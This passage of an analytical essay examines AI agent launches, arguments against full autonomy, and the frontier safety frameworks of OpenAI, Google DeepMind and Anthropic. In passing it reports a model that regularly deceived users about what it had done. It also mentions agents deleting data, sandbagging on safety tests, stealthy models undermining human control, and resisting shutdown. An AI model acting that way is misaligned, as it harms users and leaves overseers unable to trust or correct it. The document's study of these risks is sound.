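Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, advised against using the agent for high-stakes purposes until the company could "study and improve it in the wild". PC Gamer complained in its report on the launch that OpenAI seemed content to let its users discover the dangers. Those users had chosen to take part, but if the agent had helped someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims would have had no say. A net-benefit test has to include them, and it is hard to weigh many small savings of time against a small chance of mass harm.

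Anthropic had hoped to introduce agents while the stakes were low. Within about nine months, a different company had an agent product with precautions against biological weapons.

Dots, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, go much further. Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud and can work around the clock, even when its user is away. It can connect to more than 4,000 apps and asks for approval before sensitive actions, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent that never clocks out* (Keverenge, 2026). CBS News reports that Altman said people could delegate ambitious work to a Dot as they would to an engineer or a chief of staff.

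On its Japanese launch page, OpenAI promised to give people back time and peace of mind while keeping them in control. It said users would feel the real value when a Dot delivered finished work before they thought to ask for it. Unrequested work makes a need test harder to run, because the user may not have had a purpose in mind for it.

*Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (Fried, 2026) describes Dots as an answer to Muse, a popular agent from Meta. Altman told reporters to expect a version for billions of people someday, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Dots ran on GPT-6 Astra. The day before the launch, OpenAI had said it would not release the newer GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because that model regularly deceived users about what it had done.

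OpenAI reported in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra that the model produced unintended outcomes, such as deleting data or exposing confidential information, 89 per cent less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in an internal test of hard business tasks. This large improvement is useful evidence for a safety test. But customers can't work out from a relative figure how often to expect a mistake, and an agent that works all day has many more chances to make one than a chatbot does.

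In these launches, the companies relied mainly on benefits and gradual release. The journalists mentioned competition, but OpenAI did not give it as a reason in its posts about Operator, nor did Anthropic in its posts about computer use. The other two arguments support only specialized agents. Safety researchers may need agents to study in a laboratory, and defenders may need one that searches for software flaws, but neither group needs the public to have an agent that buys groceries.

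### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risk to people rises as they hand more control to AI systems. The paper grades systems by what the model decides and what people still decide.

| Type of system | What the model decides | What people still decide |
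|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything about how the program runs |
| Router | Which of several set paths the program takes | How each path works |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and with what inputs | Which tools the model can choose from |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, when, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, once the agent is running |

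Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from surveys, case studies, product descriptions and news articles. They sorted the claimed benefits and harms under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency, and considered how each would change from one level of autonomy to the next. For safety, security, privacy and flexibility, they judged that more autonomy increases the risk. One reason is that mistakes build on each other when an agent takes many steps. Another is that developers can block a dangerous action in code they wrote, but an agent that writes new code can create breaches they did not foresee.

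For assistance and efficiency, they found that both benefits and risks can grow with autonomy. Their conclusion that fully autonomous agents have "no clear benefit" therefore makes most sense as a comparison with the level below. They recommend semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control and, in their view, offer a better balance of risk and benefit. Their reasoning is close to a need test, since a less risky system would do most of the same tasks. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, a position paper from later in 2025, also opposes full autonomy.

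The researchers reasoned about the levels rather than measuring harm at each one, so the paper is better at explaining why risk might rise than at showing how steeply. Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. The example strongly supports human control over nuclear weapons, but it is much less useful for judging an agent that rearranges meetings, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo.

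The top level is also hard to apply. In the text, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", but their grading scheme mentions only creating and running new code. A Dot would count as fully autonomous under the scheme because it can build software on its own computer, but it might not meet the definition in the text because its user can limit what it does alone. Many programming agents write and run code inside a restricted environment, so a company adopting a rule against full autonomy would have to decide which definition it meant. Feng and colleagues avoid this difficulty by grading autonomy according to the user's role.

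Mitchell and colleagues also consider two arguments for full autonomy, that it would help scientists understand human intelligence and that AGI could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. They answer that people should keep some control over AGI if anyone develops it. That reply is fair unless the benefit comes from autonomy itself, as it might when an agent has to react faster than any person could.

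### An AI that answers but does not act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world from observations instead of acting in it to achieve goals. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, stating how uncertain the answers were.

To keep such a system from developing goals, the researchers suggest that developers fix its training objective independently of its interactions with the world, so that training would not reward it for influencing events. Developers could also restrict it to hypothetical questions. People could use the system to speed up scientific research, help build smarter AI more safely, and check the actions of other AI agents, blocking those that seemed too likely to cause harm.

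The proposal directly challenges the argument from large benefits, because if a Scientist AI could help cure diseases, a developer could no longer cite those cures as a reason to build agents. But the Scientist AI is still a design, and nobody has shown that such a system would match the best agents at research. Much of science also consists of running experiments, looking at the results and deciding what to try next. Researchers could do those steps themselves with the system's advice, though more slowly.

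### Demand for delegation, and how easily a model becomes an agent

One reply is that people want to hand over work, and a system that only answers questions leaves them to do it. Fried reports that Muse topped the download charts soon after its release and that people use such assistants to book travel and cancel subscriptions. In the survey by Shao and colleagues, workers on average favoured automating almost half of the tasks.

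This is good evidence that agents have benefits, but it doesn't show how much autonomy people need. Someone who wants to cancel a subscription may be happy to press the final button, as Operator's users did when it placed an order. Requiring approval is harder on long jobs, because an agent that needs it overnight has to stop until its user wakes up. A company could apply the need test to each kind of task and allow unattended work only where stopping for approval would defeat the purpose. Customer demand also doesn't reflect the interests of other people an agent might harm.

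The other reply is that a non-agentic model is easy to turn into an agent. Someone can ask it for the next step, have a simple program carry out that step, report the result to the model and repeat. Mitchell and colleagues' example code represents a multi-step agent with a two-line loop. Anthropic found that its model learned to use computers surprisingly fast after training on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor. A developer that runs a Scientist AI on its own computers could watch for people using it as an agent, but it couldn't do this if anyone could download the model.

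Building a good agent takes more work than that. Anthropic needed a lot of trial and error, and its first version completed 14.9 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model behind Operator, which reached 38.1 per cent a few months later, compared with 72.4 per cent for people. Newer agents are far more capable, and developers have spent heavily on simulated workplaces to train them in. A company that stopped paying for that training would probably slow its agents' progress but might not stop it, because general improvements in reasoning and programming also make a model better at choosing its next step.

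## Danger thresholds, and why persuasion is on some lists and not others

Training can produce capabilities that nobody aimed for, so developers can't manage the danger just by choosing their targets carefully. They also have to find out what a model can do and decide how to respond. Many explain how they will do this in a safety framework, a published policy on the capabilities they consider most dangerous. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, lists twelve companies that have one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

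### The if-then form

A safety framework consists largely of if-then rules. The company names a capability, works out how it could lead to great harm, and sets a danger threshold. It then tests its models and promises to add certain safeguards or stop if a model reaches the threshold. For instance, if an OpenAI model can give a person with basic technical training real help in making a known biological weapon, OpenAI must protect the model against misuse before releasing it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy takes the same general approach.

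This form has two advantages. First, the company makes its promise before it has the model, when no customers are waiting for it and no money depends on releasing it. Second, the rule covers capabilities the company didn't set out to build as well as those it did. Outsiders may never learn whether Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview specifically to attack browsers, but a threshold for cyberattacks applies either way.

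The weakness of thresholds is that a capability the company hasn't listed can grow to any level without triggering a response.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a policy the company introduced in 2023. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

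- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a chain of causes that leads from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** The harm would reach the scale in the definition.
- **Net new:** Nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost and with the same resources, using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
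- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People would feel the harm at once, or there would be no feasible way to put it right.

OpenAI put three capabilities on this list: biological and chemical work, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It studies five others, which it calls "Research Categories", but has not set High and Critical thresholds for them. These include acting for long periods without human direction and deliberately doing badly on safety tests.

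Nuclear and radiological weapons are also in this second group. OpenAI says that much of the necessary expertise is classified, so the company cannot fully study the risk on its own. It also cites physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. A risk can therefore stay off the main list partly because the company cannot test for it well, even if the possible harm is enormous.

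### High and Critical

Each tracked capability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. A model at the Critical level could open up a new route to severe harm, one with no ready precedent.

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention |
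| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems by itself, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |

At the High level, OpenAI must protect the model from theft during development and sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before deployment. For biology, it must have safeguards against malicious users before giving anyone outside the company access to the model. For cybersecurity, it must also have safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully before large numbers of staff use it. At the Critical level, OpenAI must have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

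OpenAI starts with automated tests to find out which level a model has reached, and decides beforehand what score would suggest that the model may have crossed a threshold. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses a request and gives it the best available tools, because a determined attacker would try to get the most out of it. OpenAI treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, since someone may later find a way to get more out of it. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can commission slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.

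The final decision is a judgement based on all this evidence, not on a score alone. OpenAI has sometimes applied the stricter rules when it could not rule out a capability. It did so with ChatGPT agent in 2025 and, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), with the Astra model a year later.

The "then" half of the rule is less exact. To show that malicious users cannot do severe harm, OpenAI might argue that the model refuses dangerous requests even when people try to trick it, that monitoring catches misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, considers version 2 clearer than its predecessor and approves of its attention to models that misbehave inside the company. It objects that the sections on safeguards don't say how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards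 are sufficient, so they commit the company to little.

OpenAI had not yet decided on safeguards for the Critical level. Its rule was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This is stricter than anything at the High level, but OpenAI itself sets the standard it must meet to resume development.

### A revision in progress

In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level, but GPT-6 Astra reached that level before the update. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, calls for a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a rewrite was under way. The following month, OpenAI released Astra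 with stronger safeguards, as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

The new version was still unfinished in late September. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said the company was working on a framework to codify such practices. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, dated 17 November 2026, still covers version 2's three tracked capabilities.

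The changes described in August concern monitoring, alignment and security throughout training. They would apply the same safety test earlier, while the company is still creating the capability rather than in the weeks before release. This is an improvement because stopping costs less at that stage.

### Google DeepMind's two levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, has a similar structure. The company looks for the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the smallest set of capabilities the model would need to do so. That set defines a "Critical Capability Level". The framework has these levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for cyberattacks, for harmful manipulation, and for AI research that could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks.

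Google DeepMind's critical levels are closer to OpenAI's High level than to its Critical threshold. They mark the point at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "Tracked Capability Levels" below some of its critical levels, for harm that is significant but less than severe. So far, it has one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and another for models that understand their own situation and can act stealthily enough to undermine human control.

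The company also sets "alert thresholds" to identify models that may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company examines it more closely and makes a plan. If the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is still acceptable, the plan may be just to move the alert threshold.

If a model reaches none of the critical or tracked levels, Google DeepMind considers its risk acceptable for the purposes of the framework. If it reaches one for misuse, the company can still release it once safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level and the model's security is adequate. Internal deployment and further development require adequate security but not those misuse safeguards. So Google DeepMind has no direct equivalent of OpenAI's Critical halt for a model that outsiders could misuse.

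In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI welcomes the tracked levels because they make the company respond before a risk becomes severe. But the two biological and chemical levels differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", and Google DeepMind doesn't define the boundary between them. The researcher also calls the definition for stealthy models notably vague.

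### Conditions for going ahead

Both companies have written safety tests. Their rules set out what staff must do before going ahead with a dangerous capability, but don't require anyone to show that the capability serves an important purpose.

OpenAI describes biological capabilities as a source of "discoveries and cures" and cybersecurity capabilities as a way to help protect vulnerable systems. But no later step requires anyone to estimate these benefits or check whether a less dangerous model could provide them. The company also says that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability". If that is right, safeguards are usually enough and there is little reason to consider leaving a capability out.

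Google DeepMind comes closer to a net-benefit test in one provision. It may accept a lower level of security if it judges that the benefits of releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, outweigh the risks. But under this provision, a lack of benefits is never a reason to hold back.

OpenAI's "net new" criterion already contains half of a need test. To decide whether a harm belongs on the list, staff have to ask whether someone could do the same damage with older tools. For the need test, they would ask whether a chemist or a security team could get the same help from older tools. OpenAI's staff evidently know how to make such comparisons, but the framework requires them only for harms.

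This narrowness has a good defence. A company's staff can test whether a model helps a novice make a weapon, but the model's future benefits are speculative and the people estimating them want to sell it. Counting benefits in the rule could also give managers an excuse to override a threshold. These are reasons to keep the safety test separate from the other tests, but a safety framework can't replace them.

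### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion in its original framework, along with cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. A model would have reached that version's Critical threshold for persuasion if it could create content strong enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*).

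OpenAI dropped persuasion from version 2, saying that the risks do not fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It said it would deal with persuasion by other means. It bans the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigates influence operations and studies how persuasive its models are. It also supports technical standards and state laws that help people find out where content came from.

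Most of these measures apply to what customers do with a model after release. None sets a level of persuasiveness at which OpenAI must add safeguards or stop. Labels showing where content came from can help someone recognise a forged photograph, but they do little about a chatbot that changes people's minds by arguing with them.

OpenAI doesn't say which of the five criteria persuasion fails. It can hardly be measurability, since researchers can compare people's opinions before and after a conversation. It is less clear whether persuasion meets the "net new" criterion. People have always persuaded one another, but no campaign in 2021 could afford a long individual conversation with every voter, and OpenAI counts scale and cost when it applies this criterion.

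Severity is a more likely reason. OpenAI measures severe harm in deaths, injuries and dollars, so an election won through mass manipulation might not qualify unless it led to violence or economic damage. The last criterion is another obstacle to listing persuasion, because opinions usually change gradually and can change back. But the consequences may be permanent. A voter who regrets being misled can't vote again in the same election, and correcting a crowd's beliefs doesn't undo an attack it has already carried out.

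Mowshowitz accepts that society has to deal with much of the problem but finds OpenAI's argument unconvincing, because he thinks no public education campaign could cope with a system that can talk almost anyone into acting against their interests. He adds that the whole point of such a framework is to track risks long before they become problems.

The second objection is stronger. When OpenAI dropped persuasion, it also believed that its models could not yet pose severe biological or cybersecurity risks, and it tracked those capabilities anyway. So the modest persuasive power of existing models can't by itself explain the different treatment. OpenAI could also have made persuasion a Research Category, as it did with nuclear weapons. Mowshowitz reports that this was the least OpenAI should have done, according to the answer its own o3 model gave when asked about the decision. A chatbot's answer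 is weak evidence, but the suggestion is sensible because it would have kept the company working on a threshold without forcing it to set one too early.

### Google DeepMind adds manipulation

Five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its list, Google DeepMind added a similar capability to its own. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes a critical level for models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes situations. The change must happen over the course of interactions with the model and be reasonably likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

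This threshold is narrower than persuasion in general. A model that talks a customer into buying a more expensive kettle or wins an occasional argument about taxes doesn't reach it. The definition gives no figure for "substantially", so an outsider who measured how much a model changed people's opinions couldn't tell whether it had crossed the threshold. Google DeepMind has not added a lower, tracked level for manipulation.

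According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), Google has developed new tests for dangerous manipulation, including some with human participants. This is relevant to the disagreement with OpenAI because a company that can test for this capability before release has less reason to rely only on society's response afterwards.

Google DeepMind classes manipulation as misuse, meaning that someone other than the developer uses the model to do harm. But a developer may also have its own reasons to want a persuasive product. A chatbot that is good at convincing people to renew a subscription, or to keep talking, would earn the developer money. A company that relies on this threshold therefore still needs another rule for its own use of persuasion.

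### OpenAI's second list

In May 2026, harmful manipulation reappeared in an OpenAI policy. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers it along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The entry on manipulation includes influence operations, interference in elections and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

OpenAI wrote this document to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which can include serious effects on fundamental rights or on society as a whole. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks to assess. OpenAI's four categories match the code's. California's law on frontier AI has no comparable category, so OpenAI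 almost certainly included manipulation because of the European rules.

The *Preparedness Framework* is still in force. When OpenAI announced its new legal framework, it called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. The two documents define those risks differently. The legal framework includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* sets a far higher threshold of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

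So the company has one list based on its own idea of severe harm and another based on what governments require. This explains how manipulation can be on only one of them, though it doesn't show that the company was right to leave it off the other.

The legal framework also does less about manipulation than its list of risks suggests. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing capability for each of the other three risks, but under manipulation it says only that its approach "remains exploratory" and may change substantially. Without a stated threshold, nobody outside the company can tell what level of capability should trigger a response.

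OpenAI's explanation is that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing a model beforehand. This makes sense for influence operations, because the danger often comes from hundreds of fake accounts working together, and investigators can see that pattern only when people are using the model. But monitoring starts after the developer has decided to build and release the capability.

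European rules may have influenced Google DeepMind as well. It added its manipulation threshold about two months after the EU published the code. Flynn and colleagues attribute the addition to the company's own research into how models manipulate people, though both explanations could be true. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google DeepMind appears to have kept a single framework, so its manipulation threshold is in the same document as its rules on weapons.

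### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The three British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025, are the best evidence on where persuasive ability comes from. The conversations covered 707 political issues, and the researchers checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

Post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent. Prompting, or changing the model's written instructions, increased it by up to 27 per cent. The researchers tried several prompting strategies, including storytelling and appeals to a person's moral values. The most effective was instructing the model to supply as many facts and as much evidence as it could. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one percentage point on average.

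When GPT-4o was told to supply more information, the proportion of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy in other cases too, but this doesn't prove that the false claims were what persuaded people. A model that makes more claims in a conversation may persuade people by the amount of evidence it offers, and also make more mistakes.

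The typical effect in these results was a change of several points on a scale of agreement, far short of getting almost anyone to act against their own interests, so they don't show that current chatbots can cause a disaster. Participants had also agreed to take part in a study, while a voter at home can close the chat. But a small average effect could decide a close election if enough people had such conversations, and a safety framework that covers only irresistible persuasion would miss it.

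### By-product or choice

Persuasive ability grew only slowly with scale, while training a small open model specifically to persuade improved it more than a tenfold increase in scale would have. A developer that wants a very persuasive model therefore probably has to train for persuasion deliberately rather than wait for scale to produce it.

Ordinary post-training lies somewhere between the two. In the experiments, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than an August 2024 version, and the difference was larger than a tenfold increase in scale would predict. OpenAI has not said that it trained the later version to change people's political views. The gain more probably came from training it to give fuller and more helpful answers. A developer can therefore make a model more persuasive without intending to, and will notice only if it measures persuasion after each round of post-training.

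Customers can also make a model more persuasive themselves by prompting it. A campaign, for example, can ask it to use more facts. This supports OpenAI's case for monitoring, but the small open model weakens that case, since anyone with modest resources could train one to persuade and run it where no company is watching.

A threshold suits persuasive ability that emerges as a by-product of training, because nobody decided to create it and somebody has to detect it. Deliberate training for persuasion is different, because a team has to propose it, build the reward and pay for the run, and a manager can ask what it is for before the work starts. Suppose a health service wanted a chatbot to help people stop smoking. The developer could first test whether a model trained only to be accurate and patient helped about as many smokers as one trained to persuade. If it did, there would be little reason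 to train for persuasion and accept the additional false claims that came with it. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework would not require the company to make that comparison, or even to measure how persuasive the new model was.

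## Weighing benefits against risks when rivals build the same thing

A company's danger threshold covers only its own models, but the public faces the combined risk from every company's models. If a rival already sells a capability with weak safeguards, a developer that doesn't build it may give up the benefits without making anyone safer. Anthropic has changed its approach to this problem across successive versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

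### From absolute limits to version 3

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would need to keep the risk of catastrophe acceptable. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an assessment published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. This limit was absolute, meaning the risk Anthropic could accept didn't depend on what other companies did.

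Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy always allowed exceptions to its safeguards, at first only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version, from October 2024, broadened this. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then urge the US government to regulate.

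Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) for version 3, released in February 2026. Version 3.4 followed in July and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. The company now argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

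Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its existing safeguards against people with basic training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. Its recommendations for the industry are more demanding. They would probably require security strong enough to stop government hackers from stealing any model that could replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

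The policy rewrite changed the starting point for future safeguards but didn't lower any already in place. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them only if competitors do the same or it has a clear lead. This matters most when nobody knows how careful the competitors are, because a lack of evidence now leaves the weaker safeguards in place instead of the strong ones. Anthropic expects that it often "will not have enough information" to tell which situation it is in.

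### A cost-benefit test for a whole company

In version 3, Anthropic also committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Staff estimate how much risk of each kind of catastrophe remains after safeguards, then assess the overall risk. They must also explain, in a "risk-benefit determination", whether Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risks, and why.

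Anthropic's policy includes a net-benefit test, which neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind requires in its safety framework. However, the policy gives no method for measuring benefits and doesn't require staff to ask whether a less risky model could provide the same benefits.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was the first under the new policy. It rated the risks from sabotage by AI models, automated research, and known chemical or biological weapons as very low. It rated the risk from new chemical or biological weapons as low, "but with substantial uncertainty".

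Anthropic argued that staying among the leading developers lets it promote especially beneficial uses of AI, make safety practices cheap enough for others to copy, and inform the world about AI. Among other examples, it cited discounts of 70 to 75 per cent for nonprofits, the more than 10,000 scientists who had used certain research tools in the previous 28 days, and its work advising governments and publishing methods for testing models.

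These figures measure activity rather than benefit. For example, we can't tell from the number of scientists using a tool what they discovered, or whether another tool would have served them as well. Anthropic didn't estimate the total value of the benefits or compare it with the expected harm. It concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because the risks were low and its position allowed "a number of potentially beneficial activities".

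A rough list of benefits may be enough if the risks are low, and Anthropic said its decision might have to depend more on the list if they rose. But METR (2026), which had access to unpublished material when it reviewed the section on automated research, found that the section didn't adequately support the "very low" rating. The test also leaves out some important harms, such as cyberattacks and lost jobs, which are not among the four risks. Anthropic deals with such problems elsewhere, but a test on behalf of society has to include them.

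A larger harm may come from speeding up other developers, which Anthropic acknowledged it could be doing by showing them what is possible, attracting investment and making models that others can copy. The company wrote that it "isn't obvious" whether faster AI development raises or lowers the overall risk, or whether it does more good than harm. Anthropic can't be confident that it passes a net-benefit test if it doesn't know whether one of its main effects on the world is good or bad.

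Anthropic's list of benefits, like OpenAI's, is too general to justify any particular capability. Anthropic weighed one specific trade-off in the February report, but it was about a safeguard. The company could filter many more biology questions to guard against new biological weapons, but this might slow medical research. Anthropic wasn't sure that any way of making the risk very low would be worth that slowdown.

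Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 reached the same overall verdict, although the company's models were by then showing early signs of speeding up research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of* (2026). Anthropic had raised its rating for harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the report in detail.

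It also gave rough estimates of the chance that someone would make and use a new biological weapon far worse than COVID-19, ranging from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 50 per decade. Mowshowitz thinks the true risk is higher than that even without AI. With estimates this far apart, the result of a cost-benefit calculation could depend almost entirely on which one the company chose.

Mowshowitz lists several benefits from the August report, including delaying the wider release of Claude Mythos Preview, refusing certain surveillance and weapons work, and supporting state safety laws. Delaying a dangerous model is a benefit only compared with a company that would have released it sooner, because the delay reduces a harm that wouldn't exist if nobody had built the model. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic some credit for these activities but notes that the company can't be objective about whether they justify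 its work.

### When a company may count its rivals' models

If Anthropic judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and relies partly on its own marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also describe the benefits, "if any", of keeping its models or advancing the frontier, and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

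In February, Anthropic didn't have to do this, because it judged that the risk would be low even if every developer had similar models and practices.

An appendix to the policy describes what Anthropic will do in three situations involving competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by its threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Evidence required | Anthropic's promise |
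|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall level of safety, and delay until it can |
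| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table doesn't include the situation that originally worried Anthropic, where several companies are close together and one is careless. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that case. A single careless competitor releases it from the second promise, however careful the others are.

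Anthropic can still choose to stop, and says it would "strongly consider" doing so in other situations. On 30 November 2026, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Anthropic therefore paused even after giving up its commitment to do so, but outsiders can no longer use the policy to predict a pause.

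OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a clause on marginal risk that lets OpenAI lower its requirements for a High or Critical capability if another developer has built or released a system with that capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do this only if it can rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

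A developer cannot invoke this clause merely because it fears what a rival might do. But a careless rival makes the condition on overall risk easier to meet, because the danger already exists. A developer that is somewhat safer than the least careful one may still not be very safe, and if every company adopted the same clause, their safety standards could all fall towards those of the least careful developer.

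The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed, requires a company to set out in advance how it will decide whether the systemic risks from its model are acceptable. The company must use measurable levels of risk and leave a margin for error. It may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must reduce them, which may mean restricting or withdrawing the model, and then assess the model again.

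This step is a safety test, and it makes no exception for a company with careless rivals. In that respect it is closer to Anthropic's 2023 policy than to its current one. Its weakness is that each company proposes its own standard of acceptable risk. A company might try to reintroduce marginal reasoning by comparing its model with those already on sale, though it would have to justify that standard to EU regulators.

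### Five developers who each add nothing

Suppose five developers each offer a model that has no safeguards and could help someone make a weapon, and an attacker needs only one. The chance of a catastrophe is 5 per cent a year if at least one model is available and zero if none is.

A developer's marginal risk is the difference between the risk with its model and the risk without it. With all five models available, the yearly risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent. If one developer withdraws its model, the other four remain and the risk is still 5 per cent, so that developer's marginal risk is zero. The same is true of the others, so the five marginal risks add up to zero. Yet if all five developers withdrew their models together, the risk would fall from 5 per cent to zero. If nobody withdraws and nothing else changes, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about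 40 per cent.

If one of the five developers withdrew its model alone, it would lose customers without improving safety. But each could safely promise to withdraw if the other four did. If all five made that promise and could check that the others kept it, they would remove the whole risk. Anthropic's promise to match competitors with strong safety measures works in a similar way.

The order in which developers release their models also matters. The first model raised the risk from zero to 5 per cent, and the next four added nothing. Developers can therefore use marginal reasoning to justify following a rival but not to justify going first, and frontier developers often go first. In August, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic probably had the most capable models in the world. A company in that position can't defend a new capability by pointing to rivals that don't have it yet.

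If a company counts only the risks it adds beyond those its rivals already create, it has to count benefits the same way. When four competitors already sell the same capability, most customers can get its benefits without a fifth seller. Anthropic applied this rule in February by focusing on benefits beyond those the industry as a whole provides. That partly explains why its list of benefits includes so much about safety practices and policy advice, and little about what customers gain from using a chatbot.

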